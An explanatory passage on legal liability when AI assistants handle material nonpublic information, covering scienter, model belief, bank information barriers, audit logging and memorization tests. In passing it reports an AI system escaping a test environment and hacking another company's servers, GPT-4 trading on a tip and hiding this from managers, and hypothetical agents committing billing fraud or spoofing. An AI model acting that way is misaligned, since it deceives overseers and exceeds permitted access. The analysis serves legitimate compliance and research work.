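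This approach is hard to apply to the Juniper assistant, because nobody wrote an instruction to recommend the target. The developer's engineers set up a training process and may never have heard of the bank. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning*, an article for technology lawyers, casts doubt on whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for machine learning. It also quotes the UK Supreme Court's more confident remark in 2018 that judges, who are used to "identifying the governing mind of a corporation", will manage to do the same for robots.

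*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains the difficulty by contrasting deterministic programs, in which each step comes from a programmer's decision, with systems that can give different outputs for the same input. But whether a person chose the rule that produced the result matters more than whether the system is random. Developers can switch off most of a language model's randomness, and its engineers would still be unable to say why it recommended a particular share.

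The majority also considered everything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned up to the moment of the trade, and it counted willful blindness as actual knowledge. This part of the ruling is more useful for AI. Suppose a compliance officer learned in March that the Juniper file was in the fine-tuning data, and left the assistant running in April, hoping it would profit from the deal. That officer would be in much the same position as a programmer who discovers a flaw and lets the program exploit it.

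Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have judged the trades by what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen himself reacted the next morning by emailing Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In version A, a reasonable manager who learned that the merger file was in the prompt would have refused to place the order, so the answer under Mance's test is clear. But he proposed the test for undoing a contract and returning a windfall, and convicting someone of fraud because of what they would have realized is a much bigger step.

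### Judging conduct instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than look for a guilty mind. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law requires proof that a human wrongdoer acted knowingly or purposely. They argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duties by replacing a human agent with software. A company that uses AI for a fiduciary's work, such as managing clients' money, would therefore owe the highest standard of care.

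Under this approach, the outcome in version A would depend on whether the bank had reasonable checks on uploads. The bank would have more trouble defending version B, because it gave merger advisers and asset managers the same index. In version C, Ayres and Balkin would divide responsibility according to each company's role. The bank selected the deal files for fine-tuning, so it would probably bear more of the blame than the company that pretrained the model.

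Their main argument is that tests of a person's actual state of mind exist to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant understood that his words were threatening, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. The weakness of this argument is that any penalty falls on people, who have liberty and can be frightened. An engineer who risked a fraud conviction for a careless upload might refuse to build a useful tool.

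US courts could not adopt this approach for securities fraud on their own, because the statute requires scienter. But the approach resembles the rules on safeguarding MNPI that the SEC applied to Virtu, because those rules depend on whether a firm's policies were reasonable. Michael and colleagues think these rules may pose a more direct risk to firms than insider trading law does, and they point out that reasonable controls need not be perfect.

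### The gap in criminal law

Peterson and Nolette argue that AI agents, which act with little human supervision, could do what would otherwise be a crime and leave no one to convict. In one example, a struggling hospital tells an agent to maximize receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts assigning false billing codes that increase what the government pays. In the other, a securities firm's agent manipulates the market while the firm's human traders are away. The agent had learned from an old copy of US law that predates the explicit ban on spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them).

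No employee in either example knowingly broke the law. Someone may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for these crimes. Due process also generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for acts they neither took part in nor knew about. A company's guilt depends on its employees' intent. Even if a court treated the agent as an employee, prosecutors would struggle to prove what the agent intended, because its decision process is largely opaque.

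The hacking incidents of 2026 raise the same problem. OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Some legal experts interviewed by the Associated Press expect criminal investigators to face an extremely high burden, since there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an executive at the software company Ivanti compares the AI companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. That comparison supports a claim of carelessness better than a charge that requires intent.

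The gap exists, but it may be narrower than Peterson and Nolette's examples suggest. A hospital administrator who sees receipts rise without an increase in patients and decides not to ask why may be consciously avoiding the truth. Each warning makes a defense of ignorance less believable. The gap is widest for a first offense that nobody could have noticed, which could describe the Juniper purchase in version A.

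Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil laws, which often have lower requirements for intent. Legislatures could also make negligence sufficient for some crimes, or hold corporate officers strictly liable, as US food and drug law already does for certain misdemeanors. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

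Making an AI agent a legal person would not necessarily settle whose knowledge counts when it makes a decision. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. An AI agent may act without any such person.

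### What it would take for a model to know something

If courts ever count a model's own knowledge, they will need some idea of what that means. Knowing something normally involves believing it, and philosophers usually describe belief as an attitude toward a proposition. Believing that the takeover will happen, for example, means taking that proposition to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted theory of what it is to have such an attitude.

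On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to speak and act as though it were true. Interpretationism attributes beliefs to a system if they predict its behavior well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that all viable interpretationist theories, and all viable dispositional theories that consider only behavior, imply that language agents have beliefs. Some versions of interpretationism might attribute beliefs to thermometers, which critics see as a reason to set a stricter standard for belief.

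Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well beliefs predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets. They then assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief and influenced every answer. For yes-or-no question *j*, the relationship was:

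logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* from other cases. These values determine how high *z* must be before the model's answer is usually "yes", and how sharply its answers change around that point.

For a new case, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required more certainty to act when the same decision was presented as a bet. The results for capable models are good evidence that "belief" usefully describes how they behave, though only for one-off decisions about something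 that is either true or false. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. The same weights can therefore support different beliefs in different conversations, which is relevant to who would hold a belief about Juniper. In version A, any such belief exists only in the conversation that contains the file. In version C, it would come from the weights and could appear in any conversation.

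Representational accounts require an internal state that stands for the fact. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such a state, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it fits together logically and survives rewording. A model that represents "the bank's client will buy the target" as true should represent the denial as false.
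- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, from cities to mergers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its answers.

Accuracy alone can mislead when judging probes, small programs designed to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France." The probes had probably detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original examples. This failure of the method does not show that the models lacked beliefs.

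Others deny that language models have beliefs. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, yet humans often track the truth because it helps them survive. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text. Their reply defeats the argument from prediction, but it does not prove that any particular model believes any particular fact. It also does not answer the separate objection that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to the world.

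### Which legal questions depend on the answer

Most of the legal questions about Juniper do not depend on whether models have beliefs. A court can decide what the engineer knew and whether the bank's controls were reasonable without settling that question. It can also decide whether the file was used, because that depends on whether the file changed the recommendation. This is a question of cause and effect, which can be investigated in the same way for a device without beliefs, such as a thermometer.

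If a court attributes the assistant's knowledge to the bank, the standards of awareness and knowing possession depend on whether the assistant can know things. In version A, the assistant would probably count as aware of the deal under both the dispositional and representational accounts, since it could state the price if someone asked. Someone who denies that models have beliefs would say that nobody involved in the trade was aware of the deal. The bank could then avoid liability under an awareness standard even though the file was in the prompt.

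Representational and dispositional accounts could differ on version C. If the weights encode the target's name but no ordinary question brings it out, the model might still have a stored belief on a representational account. On a dispositional account, the answer would depend on which questions count. A court could ask whether the model can state or act on the information under realistic conditions. Judges could apply that test without deciding whether a model has a mind, much as they already discuss what a corporation knows.

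Deception is harder to define without belief. The public reasons the Juniper assistant gave were true, so they would be a lie only if the assistant believed the merger was its real reason and meant to hide it. Manabat recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 traded on a tip and then hid this from its managers, so such deception is plausible. But even convincing evidence that a model believed a merger was coming would not establish scienter, which also requires an intent to deceive or at least reckless disregard of the risk.

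## Keeping information apart and recording who had access

Banks that both advise on mergers and manage investments faced the Juniper problem long before they had AI, and they usually handle it with an information barrier. If the barrier keeps a secret from the people who trade, nobody has to work out later whether those people used it.

### Barriers between people

A bank divides its staff into two sides. Private-side employees, such as merger advisers, routinely receive material nonpublic information (MNPI). Public-side employees, such as traders and research analysts, buy, sell or recommend securities. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025) sets out the minimum that US regulators expect of the barrier between the two sides. The bank must have written policies that limit MNPI to employees who need it for their work. It must also physically separate the two sides, consider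 separate databases, train its staff and look into suspicious trades.

The compliance department usually keeps two lists of companies. The restricted list limits trading, research and recommendations in a company's securities. The watch list is secret. Most employees can still trade in the securities of companies on it, but compliance officers monitor the trades. Juniper's target would probably start on the watch list, because employees across the bank would realize from a sudden ban on trading its shares that something was about to happen. The bank must record when and why it adds a company to either list or removes one.

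Sometimes a deal team needs help from someone on the other side of the wall. Juniper's advisers might want a research analyst who knows the target's industry to check their forecasts. Bankers call bringing her into the deal wall crossing. The compliance department should approve and monitor it, and the bank must keep a written record. The analyst then normally stops publishing research on the target until the deal is public or abandoned. If someone later questions her work, the record shows the date she learned of the deal.

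Law firms use a similar device, called an ethical screen, to keep a lawyer away from a matter. Ethics rules treat lawyers in the same firm as sharing what they know, an idea that securities law mostly does not accept. When one lawyer has confidential information from a former client, the rules therefore generally bar the whole firm from acting against that client in the same matter. Many US states make an exception for a lawyer who has changed firms, if the new firm promptly screens the lawyer and notifies the former client.

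Information often gets past barriers between people through conversation. In 2012 the SEC's staff reported on the barriers at 19 brokerage firms. *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, describes frequent undocumented contact between employees who had material nonpublic information (MNPI) and those who traded. At some firms, senior executives "above the wall" received MNPI while managing traders, and nobody recorded what they had learned. Online data rooms logged everyone who opened a deal's files, but firms did not always keep the logs after the deal closed. The better practices the SEC (2012) mentioned included monitoring which employees had opened confidential electronic files.

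An AI assistant that serves both sides of the wall is in much the same position as an executive above it, but it takes part in far more conversations. All of its conversations can be logged, unlike the executive's.

### The duties behind the barriers

Congress made such policies compulsory in 1988, after several insider trading scandals. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act applies to firms that manage other people's investments. Both sections require a firm to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent the misuse of MNPI. At the Juniper bank, Section 15(g) would normally cover the merger advisers and Section 204A the asset-management arm.

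Like the Virtu case, the SEC's 2008 case against Chanin Capital, which Sacks and Blau cite, concerned a firm's policies and identified no illegal trades. The statutes do not specify which procedures are enough, but a 1988 congressional report gave examples, including restricting access to files likely to contain MNPI.

A barrier can also give the bank a defense to insider trading. The defense is in paragraph (c)(2) of Rule 10b5-1, which the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* reproduces. A firm must prove two things:

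- The individual who made the investment decision was not aware of the information.
- The firm had reasonable policies to ensure that people making such decisions would not trade illegally. These may restrict trading in the affected securities or keep the decision-makers from learning the information.

The SEC wrote this defense for firms in which one employee knows a secret and another trades. In version A of Project Juniper, the portfolio manager was unaware of the deal, so the bank appears to meet the first condition. A regulator could reply that a manager who buys whatever the assistant recommends is not really making the decision. If the assistant placed orders by itself, the bank might have no individual to name, and it is unclear whether the defense would apply.

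The second condition is the bigger problem in version B, because the bank would have to persuade a court that its policies were reasonable despite the shared index.

### Applying the barriers to AI

Michael and colleagues suggest that firms extend their information barriers to AI by separating data by deal team or client, limiting which models and users can reach it, and requiring approval before a model uses sensitive material. They add that industry standards are still forming, so there is no official checklist. Each of these controls blocks a different route by which information could leak.

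**Permissions at retrieval.** The bank's search software can apply each employee's file permissions before any text goes to the model, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. This stops employees from using the assistant to get around those permissions. It fails if the permissions are out of date or too broad, or if the software relies on what users say about themselves. Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026), in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, imagine an intern who tells a company's assistant that she is a board member and asks about acquisition targets. The assistant lists them from old board minutes. A check based on the intern's login would have withheld the minutes.

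Some researchers want the model itself to enforce permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) observes that models often use all the information available without recognizing limits on access. Its method teaches a model to compare the user's permissions with those the question requires, and to refuse if they do not match. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produces distinct patterns of internal activity in a model under different permissions. They use a small set of examples to find a typical pattern for each permission level, then push the model's activity toward the pattern for the current user's level. This requires no further training.

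Such methods may reduce leaks, but they are a poor substitute for keeping the file out of the prompt. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can appear to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed policies. Even when a model correctly refuses to disclose information, or is told to ignore it, the model has already received it, which may be enough to meet a standard of awareness or knowing possession.

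*Role-Conditioned Refusals* also points out that permissions for a language model must limit what it can infer, as well as which records it can return. Suppose the manager cannot open the merger file but can search the bank's travel bookings. The assistant might guess the deal from four trips by merger advisers to the target's head office.

Giving each deal a separate index makes one wrong permission setting less likely to expose everything. The manager's search would not cover the Juniper index, which would prevent the cross-deal contamination in version B. But an adviser could still save the file in the wrong place, or describe the deal in a market overview that both sides can read. A trader with a login to the merger team's assistant could also ask it about Juniper.

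Wall crossing is fairly easy to adapt to an assistant. The research analyst would get access to the Juniper index, with a recorded approval and an end date. The lists need more care, because if the assistant refused to discuss companies on the watch list but discussed all others, anyone could discover the list by asking about one company after another. It is safer not to give the assistant access to the watch list and to have compliance officers check its recommendations against the list afterward.

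**Separate models or adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model without changing the original weights. A bank could train one adapter on Juniper and load it only for the Juniper team. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes two such designs. AdapterSwap trains separate adapters for different access levels, then selects and combines them when a user asks a question. PermissionedLLMs groups records that require the same credentials into a domain and uses fine-tuning to control access to each domain.

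If the bank had done this, version C would be much easier to judge, because the portfolio manager's answers would have come from weights that had never been trained on the file. The bank could also delete the Juniper adapter when the deal ended. The disadvantage is that the bank would have to maintain many adapters, perhaps hundreds if it is large. The separation also fails if someone puts a document in the wrong training set, if the software loads the wrong adapter, or if the original model had already learned the secret.

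A ban on training on client data keeps one client's information out of the weights that produce answers for another. Under Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, because the lawyer has to explain the particular risks. Hyunsoo Kim, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, highlights two risks that can arise within a single firm. The tool could disclose information to someone whom an ethical screen is supposed to exclude, or draw on one client's secrets in work for another. The opinion is advisory, but its reasoning applies equally well to a bank whose two departments share a model that learns from both.

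Many firms buy a private version of an AI tool whose vendor promises not to train on their data. These firms can still do their own fine-tuning, as the bank did in version C. Norris and colleagues advise companies to ask whether everyone who will use a model could already see all of its training data. They recommend asking before training because information is difficult to remove from a trained model.

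**Deletion of stored memory.** If one of Juniper's advisers transfers to asset management, notes that the assistant saved from her earlier conversations could go with her. The bank can prevent this by keeping a separate memory for each deal or by deleting her stored memory when she moves. Deletion fails when copies remain elsewhere. For example, a ChatGPT memory can remain after the conversation it came from is deleted. Deletion can also destroy evidence, so the bank should remove the notes from the assistant but keep a copy in an archive that only compliance officers can open.

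**Logs of what the model received.** A log can show afterward whether the other controls worked, though it does not block any information itself. Ordinary file logs are often inadequate for this. If an assistant opens documents through its own account, the file server may record thousands of visits by the assistant without recording which employee's question led to each one. People sharing accounts caused the same problem in the Virtu case.

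### The Virtu case

Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer owned by Virtu Financial, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. According to the SEC (2023), from about January 2018 to April 2019 practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates could open a database of customers' completed orders, using either of two generic usernames and passwords that employees widely shared. The database included customers' names, the securities they bought or sold, the prices and the volumes. A trader who saw a large institution buying throughout the day could guess that it would continue the next day, and buy before it did.

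During this period Virtu told customers that only employees who needed the data could see it. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) notes that Virtu identified deficiencies in August 2018 but, according to the SEC, did not fix them until April 2019. *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*, a Reuters story reposted by Tiger Brokers, reports Virtu's account that it voluntarily told the SEC about the problem in 2019 and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into the database.

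The SEC sued both companies in September 2023. It accused Virtu Americas of violating Section 15(g), and it accused both companies of misleading customers, under fraud provisions that require only negligence. It did not allege that anyone had traded on the data or opened it improperly. Sidley's *U.S. SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) contrasts this with a 2011 case in which the SEC alleged that a firm's own traders had used customers' information.

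Virtu described the danger as hypothetical. In a statement that appears in TipRanks' *Virtu Financial announces SEC lawsuit against the company*, it said there was "no evidence" of improper access or use. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that nobody misused the data. The SEC alleged that Virtu did not know which employees were opening the database and so could not test for misuse. Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, reports that Virtu therefore could not determine whether its traders had traded on the information. This would have made it hard for the SEC to prove misuse, and just as hard for an honest trader at Virtu to rule it out.

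In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025), lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier decision on Section 15(g) directly addressed the issues in the case. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) describes the settlement that ended the case on December 2, 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent court order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped the fraud claims against Virtu Americas and all claims against its parent, and cannot bring them again.

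The case settled, so no court decided whether failing to record access is enough to violate Section 15(g). The missing records may even have helped Virtu, since the SEC would have needed evidence of misuse to allege insider trading. Missing records are worse for a firm that has to prove its own innocence. The Juniper bank would have to do so if it relied on the defense in Rule 10b5-1(c)(2), or if a court presumed use from possession, as in *Adler* and under EU law. Without a record of which files the search returned in version B, the bank could not show that the merger file had stayed out of the prompt.

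### What to record

A bank can prove that a file was not used only if it made the right records before anyone became suspicious. No regulator has published a list of such records for AI. To answer the questions about Juniper, the bank would need at least these:

- The individual who made each request, that person's department and the time. For an automated task, the person responsible for it.
- The complete prompt, including attachments, standing instructions, stored memories and the results of any tools.
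- Every document or passage that the search returned, with its version, and the permissions that applied at that moment.
- The exact model and settings, including any adapter.
- The answer, and any order that followed from it.
- Approvals for wall crossings and for new data sources, and the contents of the restricted and watch lists on that date.
- For each fine-tuned model, a list of its training documents, who approved them and who could use the model.

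The surrounding software should write the log, because a model's own account of what it read may be wrong. The bank also has to protect the log from later changes. The log will contain MNPI, so it needs its own barrier, and the bank should record who opens it.

Developers' default retention periods are too short for this purpose. A developer may delete its copy of a prompt after 30 days, but the SEC sued Virtu more than four years after the period in question. Banks therefore need to keep their own copies for years.

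Even a complete log of the training documents would not settle version C, because it cannot show whether the model retained the target's name.

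## Testing whether a model holds a piece of information

In version C of Project Juniper, the bank has to test the model itself, but it knows which documents it used for fine-tuning. Testing is harder for outsiders. If the target company suspects that an AI developer trained a model on the company's leaked files, it probably cannot see the developer's list of training documents.

An investigation can find that the text was in the training data, that the model can reproduce it, or that the model can answer questions that depend on it. The first finding, which researchers call membership, shows only access. The other two are evidence of possession, but a model may be able to do one without the other. Authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*,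 reply that a model could learn enough for a summary from a book's Wikipedia page. Conversely, a model might complete the standard disclaimer in the Juniper file word for word without having retained anything about the deal.

### What counts as memorization

Memorization is the retention in the weights of specific content from the training data. Researchers usually measure it through probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these gives the probability that it will produce a whole passage. For a prompt *p* and a passage of tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*:

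Pr(passage | *p*) = Pr(*y*₁ | *p*) × Pr(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × Pr(*yₙ* | *p*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)

The probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 will produce the full passage about once in 200 attempts.

A high probability can also mean that the passage is easy to predict, or that the prompt revealed it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues illustrate this with a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 13B to output the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take, but it worked equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the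 model was trained. An investigator who asks the Juniper assistant to confirm the target's name would make a similar mistake, because the question already contains the name.

Cooper and colleagues therefore compare the suspect passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. If there are *N* of these, the test gives:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

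Suppose the bank has 99 deal memos that are similar to the Juniper memo in length, format and date, but that it never used for training. If the Juniper memo scores higher than all of them, the *p*-value is 1/100. A smaller *p*-value would require more memos.

Cooper and colleagues define a passage as extractably memorized if its score is too high for ordinary predictability to explain and a fixed procedure is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

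Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of training on one document. For a document *x*, it is the average accuracy on *x* of models trained on data that includes *x*, minus the average accuracy on *x* of models trained on similar data without it. A famous poem can score close to zero even if every model recites it, because the models would have learned it from other copies, whereas a secret that appears in only one file can score high. This definition comes closest to what people mean when they say a model learned something from a particular document, but measuring it requires training several models. The bank could repeat its fine-tuning a few times, but nobody is likely to repeat a large model's pretraining to settle a dispute about one memo.

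### How much large models memorize

Earlier estimates suggest that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). These averages depend heavily on the model, the data and the method.

Long verbatim matches are rarer than short ones but much better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. They gave it 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original. The next 10 tokens matched 7.54 percent of the time. But the false-positive rate, estimated from Wikipedia entries written after the training cutoff, was 1.84 percent, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For the next 50 tokens, the match rate was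 0.74 percent and the false-positive rate was 0.04 percent.

Repetition in the training data also makes a model more likely to reproduce a passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens 0.9 percent of the time for passages that occurred once in its training data, and 48.5 percent of the time for those that occurred at least ten times. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 26 prompts, though a second model gave a similar 45 percent. The lower rate could badly understate the risk for the Juniper file, even if the file was included only once, because merger files often contain many drafts of the same paragraphs and fine-tuning may go through the same examples several times.

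An average can also hide large differences between documents. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, comparing each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They measured the probability of overlapping 50-token passages throughout each book and counted a passage as memorized if its probability exceeded the highest in the later book, excluding quotations from older works. (The later *Hunger Games* novel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen.) By this measure the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. A document's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence of how much of it the model retained.

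Testing only for exact matches misses some of what models retain. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that the model had no chance of producing exactly, but an 86 percent chance of producing with at most five tokens changed. Such changes rarely matter for a secret. For example, "the client will acquire" and "the client is acquiring" reveal the same deal.

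### Testing for the facts

The Juniper secret consists of a few facts, so the bank should also test whether the model can state them in any wording. It could ask both the fine-tuned model and the original model which company the client is likely to buy and at what price. Both might name the target, since analysts may already consider it an obvious candidate. If only the fine-tuned model gives the exact offer price, that is much stronger evidence that it holds the secret, because many prices are plausible and public information would not reveal which one is right.

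The original model is an imperfect comparison. The other deal documents in the fine-tuning data could have taught the fine-tuned model which industries interest the bank's clients, which could make it name the target more often. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on everything except the Juniper file would rule out this explanation.

### Membership inference

An outsider can try to find out whether a document was in the training data by using membership inference, a statistical test that usually relies on how well the model predicts the text. In the simplest version, the document is classified as training data if the model's average error on it is low enough. In an early paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested models trained on hospital discharge records, where a patient's presence in the dataset is enough to reveal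 something private.

To decide what counts as "low enough", a tester needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag this document if the model had never trained on it. Researchers who train small models can measure this rate by training more models without the document. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot measure it for a large commercial model because they do not know the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model.

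The usual substitute is a set of documents that the developer could not have used, such as articles published after the training cutoff. But these mention newer events and people, so a model may predict them less well than older articles even if it trained on neither group. Comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it only works for documents from that short period. The developer may also have collected articles from that source well before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested documents would be in the training data.

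Another problem with comparing a published text to its unpublished drafts is that a model can assign the published version a higher probability without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias use that name. This is less of a problem for a confidential memo, which nobody has reviewed or quoted, unless its contents have leaked.

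Similar documents can cause false positives too. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu found that the tests often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company responding by showing how often it fails on similar records. The Juniper bank could reply the same way if it had trained on another memo from the same template.

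This criticism also applies to Cooper and colleagues, who use texts from after the cutoff for comparison and accept that their results are only as good as the match between the two sets of texts. Their effect is larger, however. A slight difference in topic or style could explain a slightly lower error, but it is a poor explanation for a model reproducing several distinctive sentences. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that extracting long passages from a model is convincing evidence that it was trained on them.

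### What a positive result is worth

Even if the error rates are known, a positive result can be weak evidence. Suppose a test catches 20 percent of true members and wrongly flags 1 percent of other documents. Suppose also that, before the test, there was a 5 percent chance that the document was in the training data. Out of 10,000 such documents, 500 are members and the test flags 100 of them. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 others. The chance that a flagged document is a member is therefore:

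(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an accusation based on a positive result would be wrong almost half the time. A negative result is even less informative, since it lowers the chance of membership only from 5 percent to about 4 percent. If other evidence, such as emails, made it 50 percent likely that the developer had received the file, a positive result would raise the chance to about 95 percent.

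Real tests may perform worse on financial text. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 42,800 short prompts about 50 large US companies, such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at". They calculated five membership scores for each prompt and tested whether they could use the scores to distinguish prompts dated before a model's training cutoff from later ones. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the scores together identified 18.7 percent of the earlier prompts. This fell to 2.6 percent when no date appeared in both the data used to build the test and the data used to evaluate it. At that detection rate, and with a 5 percent prior, a positive result would give only a 12 percent chance of membership.

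Roy and colleagues then took each date separately and asked which of the seven models had it in their training period. The best scores seemed almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But the newer models, which had later cutoffs, also predicted nearly all text better than the older ones. After adjusting for each model's usual scores, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, so the original scores had mostly reflected which model was being tested.

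One combined score separated the two groups perfectly because it included the distance between the date and the training cutoff, which Roy and colleagues had used to define the groups. A test that asks a model to recall an outcome from the date alone avoids this circularity. The first version of *MemGuard-Alpha* reported that filtering out memorized forecasts greatly improved trading results, but the second version withdraws that claim after an audit found errors, including trading costs charged only to the competing strategies.

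The study is strong evidence against using these scores to filter forecasts, but weaker evidence about a particular leaked file. The models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and the prompts were templates that Roy and colleagues wrote. A date before the cutoff also does not prove that the model trained on that day's share price.

### Canaries

A document's owner can avoid the problem of finding a fair comparison by planting a canary, a unique random text whose later appearance proves that a model trained on the data. The bank could put a random reference code in each merger file. A code of five characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from A to F, has 16⁵ = 2²⁰ possible values, or 1,048,576. After training, the bank has the model calculate the probability of every possible code in the same sentence and ranks them from most to least probable. The canary's score is:

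score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

First place scores 20, because log₂(1) is zero. If the model had never trained on the code, its chance of first place would be one in 1,048,576. Place 1,024 scores 10, and the same model's chance of doing at least that well would be about one in a thousand. In general, its chance of scoring *s* or higher is at most 2⁻ˢ, which follows from a bound that Zhang and colleagues prove. The bound holds however the developer trained the model, so the test doesn't require training another model for comparison.

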